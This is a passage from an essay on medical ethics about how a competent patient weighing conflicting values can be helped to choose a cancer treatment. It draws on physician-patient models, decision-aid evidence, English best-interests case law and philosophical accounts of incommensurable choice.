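Somebody has to choose between the shop owner's treatments, however good the advice she gets. A competent adult may refuse any treatment, so her doctor can't impose the intensive one. But her right to decide doesn't settle how much help she should get in deciding. The doctor could press her to accept the intensive treatment, or give her the survival figures and leave the decision to her.

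### Four kinds of doctor

Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* describes four ways a doctor might behave. Like Weber's spheres, the models are ideal types, and a real doctor may move between them.

| Model | What the doctor assumes about the patient's values | What the doctor does | Who sets the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Doctor and patient share the same objective values | Picks the treatment and encourages the patient to agree | The doctor |
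| Informative | The patient already knows what they want | Supplies the facts and carries out the patient's choice | The patient alone |
| Interpretive | The patient's values are unclear or in conflict | Helps the patient work out what they want | The patient, with help |
| Deliberative | The patient's values may change through discussion | Argues for the values that seem most worthwhile | The patient, after hearing the doctor's case |

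"Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship" describes how four kinds of doctor would advise a 43-year-old woman with early breast cancer, who has recently divorced and gone back to work. The paternalistic doctor tells her to have radiation and chemotherapy, because a few months of hardship are worth the possible extra years. The informative doctor explains the survival figures and the conflicting studies of chemotherapy, and recommends nothing. The interpretive doctor hears how much else is going on in her life, suggests radiation without chemotherapy, and asks whether that reflects what she wants. The deliberative doctor recommends radiation and a clinical trial of chemotherapy, partly because taking part would help future patients. All four have the same evidence, so their advice differs because of the values behind it.

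Few doctors now defend the paternalistic model except in emergencies, when stopping to get consent could cause irreversible harm. The shop owner's case isn't an emergency, since she has until the end of the month. The informative model is what many people mean by respecting a patient's choice, but it assumes that the patient has settled priorities and lacks only facts. If the shop owner is torn between the boy and a fifth year of life, more survival statistics won't help her much.

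Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model. They think autonomy requires more than picking from a list, because people can examine and change their own desires, and often need someone to talk to as they do. They also point out that doctors already urge smokers to value their health more, and that we expect them to.

Critics answer that doctors have no special knowledge of how health ranks against other goods. Emanuel and Emanuel try to limit this problem by allowing the doctor only to persuade, and only about "health-related" values, meaning those that affect the illness and its treatment or are affected by them. But the intensive treatment affects the guardianship and the pilgrimage, so by this definition the doctor could argue with the shop owner about both. If the doctor kept to health narrowly defined, the discussion would omit most of what the shop owner finds difficult.

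The interpretive model seems better for her, and Emanuel and Emanuel allow exceptions for patients like her. They describe a 65-year-old woman with leukaemia who has firmly decided against more chemotherapy if the disease returns. It returns a few months before her first grandchild is due, and she no longer knows what to do. They think a doctor would probably be right to help her sort out her own values instead of arguing for better ones. But a doctor with little time may pass off personal opinions as the patient's, and a frightened patient may go along with them. The doctors who described steering patients towards their preferred treatment might easily do this without noticing.

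### Matching patients with like-minded doctors

Veatch thought doctors could not know what was best for a patient. In *Abandoning Informed Consent* he proposed a more radical solution, which was to pair patients with professionals who share their deepest values. A doctor would still have to guess which treatment would suit the patient, but one with similar values should guess better. People already do a little of this when they look for an obstetrician who orders few tests or a cardiologist who tries diet before surgery.

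White and Zimbelman objected that the proposal was impossible on Veatch's own terms. To make a match, somebody has to find out the patient's deepest values. If a doctor can't do that by talking to her, it is hard to see how a hospital administrator could. If an administrator can, so can the doctor, and there is less need for a match.

Even a doctor whose outlook perfectly matched the shop owner's wouldn't know how she weighs one value against another. A doctor of her own faith might think a pilgrimage matters a great deal and still not know how much of her savings she would give up for it. She would presumably also want this doctor to feel as she does about family and to be an oncologist who treats people near her home, and there may be no such person. The proposal is most useful where one value settles nearly everything, as it may for a Jehovah's Witness who wants a surgeon willing to operate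 without blood transfusions.

### Do decision aids help?

A decision aid, such as a booklet, video or website, is a cheaper way to bring a patient's priorities into the choice. It states the decision, describes the evidence on each option, and helps patients consider how much the benefits and harms matter to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey and colleagues, 2024), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared an aid with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

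Jenkins reports in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* that people who used decision aids knew more about their options, had a more accurate idea of the risks and felt better informed. Their choices also matched their values more clearly. Since the aids seem to work and didn't make consultations much longer, the case for using them is strong.

Nobody knows whether decision aids make patients' lives go better. Jordan (2024), in *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, points out that no study measured health outcomes linked to patients' preferences, and that too few looked at whether people stuck to the option they chose. A choice can match the values someone states when making it and still turn out badly. Stacey and colleagues also found that 161 of the trials reported too little about whether participants and staff knew who had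 received an aid, which matters when a trial measures how informed people feel.

An aid can also leave goods out. One for the shop owner's cancer would presumably cover survival and side effects, which concern every patient with the disease, but not her court hearing, which its designers couldn't have known about. She would do better with an aid that left space for her to add her own concerns.

### Can people predict what they will get used to?

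All these methods rely on the patient's judgement of how her life would go, and that judgement is often wrong. The physician Peter Ubel and colleagues have found that healthy people expect to be much less happy with an illness or disability than patients who have one say they are. People imagine the loss vividly and forget that they will adapt to it.

A mistake like this can reverse a decision. Leaving aside the boy and the pilgrimage, suppose the intensive treatment would leave the shop owner permanently weak. She scores a year at her present strength at 5 and expects a year of weakness to be worth 3. By her estimate, five years with the intensive treatment are worth 5 × 3 = 15 and four years with the milder one are worth 4 × 5 = 20, so she chooses the milder one. But if she would get used to being weak after a year, and each later year would be worth 4.5, the intensive treatment would actually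 be worth 3 + (4 × 4.5) = 21.

It doesn't follow that she would adapt to everything. Getting used to weak legs is little evidence that she would get used to a house without her grandson. Even if she became happy again, only a hedonist would have to conclude that she had lost nothing.

People can also settle for too little. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have both argued that someone who has long been poor or badly treated may stop wanting what seems out of reach. The shop owner might say she is content with the local hospital because she has never thought of specialist care as something for people like her. Her stated preference would then be a poor guide to her well-being, and a doctor who simply recorded it would let her down.

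These are good reasons to give a patient more help. A doctor can describe how former patients live now, introduce her to some of them, or ask what she would choose if she didn't have to consider money. But these are much weaker reasons to overrule her, partly because her advisers haven't lived with the outcomes she faces either. In the laryngectomy study, the health care providers as a group were wrong about how much survival patients would give up to keep their voices.

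According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no theory of well-being implies that patients always do better by choosing for themselves. It gives the hypothetical example of patients who refuse a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would later be glad to have had. But protecting people's welfare is only one justification for requiring consent. Others include a person's claim over her own body and the need to prevent assault and deceit. If one of these is right, evidence that patients misjudge their future happiness, and so sometimes choose badly, does not show that anyone else may choose for them.

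### How English courts decide for someone else

Sometimes the patient can't choose, for example because of a coma or a severe mental illness. In England and Wales, the decision-maker must then act in the patient's best interests under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. They must consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and consult people close to the patient where practicable. The Court of Protection decides cases that the family and doctors can't resolve.

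The leading case is *Aintree v James* (2013). A hospital trust wanted permission to withhold three invasive treatments, including resuscitation, from David James, who was gravely ill. The trial judge refused, giving great weight to his close family life. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. One of its judges, Sir Alan Ward, held that Mr James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests, a view close to what Hawkins calls welfare medicalism.

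The UK Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. Lady Hale said that decision-makers must consider a patient's "welfare in the widest sense, not just medical but social and psychological". A treatment could be worthwhile without curing anything if it returned the patient to a life *he* would find worth living. A court could not ask what a reasonable patient would want, as another appeal judge had suggested, because the purpose of the test is to see the matter from this patient's point of view. But his wishes wouldn't automatically prevail. The Supreme Court still upheld the Court of Appeal's order, because Mr James had become much more ill by the time of that appeal.

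The test would suit the shop owner's case well if she lost the capacity to decide. A judge could take account of her faith and her grandson, since the official report behind the Act said that best interests might include a person's concern for others. But Lady Hale repeated an earlier court's view that logically there can be only one best option. If two treatments are incommensurable for a patient, there is no best option, yet a judge still has to make an order.

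In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), Mr B was in much the same position as Mr Johnson with his gangrenous toe, except that Mr B lacked capacity. He was 73, with diabetes, a long-standing psychotic illness and a foot so badly infected that he would probably die within days unless surgeons amputated. With the operation he might live for about three years, though a doctor called this a "very approximate guess", and he refused it. He had heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary for many years, and he said he wasn't afraid of dying because the angels had told him he was going to heaven. He also believed that his leg would heal if he was allowed to use it.

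The trust argued that Mr B's religious beliefs deserved very little weight because they were closely connected to his illness. Mr Justice Peter Jackson, who had also tried the James case, disagreed. He thought it wrong to discount anyone's beliefs automatically because of a mental disability, and described Mr B's faith as "an intrinsic part of who he is". He spent over an hour with Mr B in hospital before deciding.

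A surgeon, John Scurr, gave evidence that similar patients had come to terms with losing a limb, and Jackson counted the possibility of Mr B adapting as a point in favour of the operation. But staff would have had to sedate Mr B to overcome his resistance, and his missing foot would have reminded him continually that they had ignored his wishes. He would never have gone back to living on his own. Scurr's evidence therefore carried less weight than it would have for a patient who was merely frightened of an operation. Jackson remarked that "there is a difference between fighting on someone's behalf and just fighting them" and refused to authorise the amputation.

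Jackson also opposed a proposal to presume that a patient's wishes are decisive unless there is good reason to depart from them, because he thought it would only start arguments about what counted as a good reason. Series (2016) observes in *The Place of Wishes and Feelings in Best Interests Decisions* that his ruling strongly emphasised the patient's wishes and values but set no new precedent.

Later judges have reached different results in cases about faith. In 2025 Mrs Justice Theis refused to let a hospital trust withdraw life support from YD, a man in a permanent vegetative state. According to PILA's *Court of Protection of England & Wales Refuses Withdrawal of Life Support* (2025), his two partners said he believed strongly in spiritual healing and would have wanted treatment to continue.

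The following year, the same judge decided the case of QM, a 33-year-old Roman Catholic mother of two with a catastrophic brain injury. Hempsons' *Testing the limits of best interests* (2026), written by the hospital trust's solicitors, reports that Theis accepted ending treatment would go against QM's beliefs. But QM was getting worse and was probably in pain, and the judge concluded that the burdens of treatment outweighed everything in its favour. In both cases the hospital wanted to stop treatment, while continuing it would have been in keeping with the patient's faith as well as prolonging their life.

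A court can't infer a patient's wishes from their religion alone. In *NHS South East London Integrated Care Board v JP & Ors*, the court heard compelling evidence that a man would not have wanted to be left as he was, despite his religious beliefs. His partner of thirty years had told the hospital this years before the case came to court.

Who gets to apply the best-interests test is now in dispute. In a 2026 case about a 68-year-old man who had had several strokes, the Court of Appeal held that a hospital can't avoid the test by calling the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment a "clinical decision" (Solicitors Journal, *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier*, 2026). Evangelicals Now's *Court questions* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court will decide whether health authorities must bring disagreements about such withdrawals to court. The Court of Appeal's view fits Veatch's argument, because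 medical training doesn't qualify someone to decide whether a life is worth prolonging.

### Choosing an option that nothing beats

The shop owner is competent, so no judge will choose for her, and she needs a way to choose. Amartya Sen's rule, developed in a 1997 article, lets her take any treatment as long as no available alternative is better than it. This rules out the more distant hospital and leaves the other two treatments. Over a series of choices, she can guard against money pumps by remembering what she has already turned down.

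Its main weakness is that it may give only a partial justification, as Boot argues in *Problems of Incommensurability*. The shop owner can defend choosing the milder treatment by saying that the intensive one isn't better, but she could have defended the intensive one in the same way. Boot thinks this often doesn't matter in personal decisions but does in public ones, where a judge owes the losing side a reason. The shop owner's choice is mostly personal, but she may one day have to explain it to her grandson.

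### A minimum for each good

Herbert Simon's satisficer, who takes the first option that is good enough, can set a separate minimum for each good. The shop owner might insist on three years of expected survival, the boy staying with family, 5,000 euros in the bank and one visit to the shrine. If the milder treatment meets all four conditions and the intensive one doesn't, she can stop looking. She doesn't have to decide how many months of life a pilgrimage is worth, and longer survival can't make up for the boy having to live away from family.

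The method depends on how well she sets the minimums. A treatment offering a month less than three years fails, however well it does on everything else. If she accepts the first treatment that passes, she may miss another that is better in every respect, so she should apply Sen's rule as well. The harder problem is when no treatment meets all four conditions, because she then has to lower one, and choosing which one raises the same conflict again. Simon expected people to lower their standards when they couldn't find anything that met them. That is sensible when the standards are unrealistic, but it is also how people come to settle for too little.

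### Making an end more specific

In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, the philosopher Henry Richardson suggests that people can often resolve a conflict by working out more exactly what they want. The shop owner says she wants to bring up her grandson. But he is nine, and on the average figures she will die when he is thirteen or fourteen, whichever treatment she has. On reflection, she may decide she wants him to be settled with people who love him before she dies.

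If the boy's aunt will share his care, the court may not need the shop owner to attend in person. The shop owner may also find that what matters to her about the pilgrimage is praying at the shrine, which she could visit by car for a weekend before treatment starts. Neither the boy's care nor the pilgrimage would then rule out the intensive treatment. Her doctor could help her work this out, since this kind of conversation is part of the interpretive model.

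Redefining her aims can hide a loss. If she really wanted to walk to the shrine, calling a car journey a pilgrimage doesn't give her what she wanted. Richardson's safeguard is that the new aims should fit well with her other commitments, but more than one set of aims may fit. She could just as reasonably decide that she wants to spend every day she can with the boy while she still has her strength, which favours the milder treatment. Boot doubts that approaches like this can always avoid weighing the goods, and in this case they can't. She should still try rethinking her aims early, because it may reveal an option that nobody had suggested to her.

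### Judgement without a formula

Thomas Nagel argued in "The Fragmentation of Value" (1979) that people can sometimes decide well between different kinds of value without a general rule for comparing them. They do so through what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which shows in particular decisions over time, though Nagel didn't think it would resolve every conflict. On this view, the shop owner could learn all she can about both treatments, talk to people who know her well, and then judge that the boy needs her more than she needs a fifth year. She would have reasons for that judgement, even if she couldn't turn them into weights.

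Jackson decided Mr B's case by judgement. He listed four considerations in favour of the operation and nine against, gave none of them a number, and reached what he called a clear conclusion. A psychiatrist who had also met Mr B reached the opposite conclusion "by a very fine margin", then told the court that he didn't know where the balance lay and that he expected his colleagues to disagree widely too. The main weakness of relying on judgement is that when two careful people disagree, neither has a calculation for the other to check, and an outsider can't easily tell wisdom from prejudice. This matters less when people decide for themselves, since they don't have to convince anyone else.

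### Committing to one option

Ruth Chang's proposal applies to options that are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. In *Hard Choices* she distinguishes reasons that the facts give us from reasons that we create by committing ourselves to something. When the first kind leaves two options on a par, the second can decide between them. If the shop owner commits herself wholeheartedly to raising her grandson, the time she would have with him becomes a stronger reason to choose the milder treatment. Chang thinks people create such reasons whenever they commit themselves to a spouse or a cause, and that doing so helps make them who they are.

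The shop owner doesn't have to commit. She could drift into the milder treatment because the hospital is nearby, and Chang accepts that this would be rational too. But the shop owner would then miss a chance to shape her own life.

It is hard to see how a commitment can justify itself. The shop owner could have committed herself to living as long as possible instead, and that would have given her a stronger reason for the intensive treatment. So the reason she creates can't be what guided her to create it. Chang could answer that this is the freedom she is describing, and that the facts still limit it. If the intensive treatment were better for the shop owner, committing herself to the milder one wouldn't make it a good choice. So she has to know that the options are on a par before she relies on a commitment, but she may simply not know which is better. Commitments are also easier to undo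 than treatments. Chang says that a person can withdraw a commitment a moment later, but if the tumour has spread by the time the shop owner withdraws hers, the intensive treatment may no longer be possible.

If Chang is right, though, there are some choices that nobody else can make well for the shop owner, even if they know her priorities perfectly. A doctor can't commit her to her grandson. A judge couldn't either if she were unconscious, but could find out what she had committed herself to while she was well.
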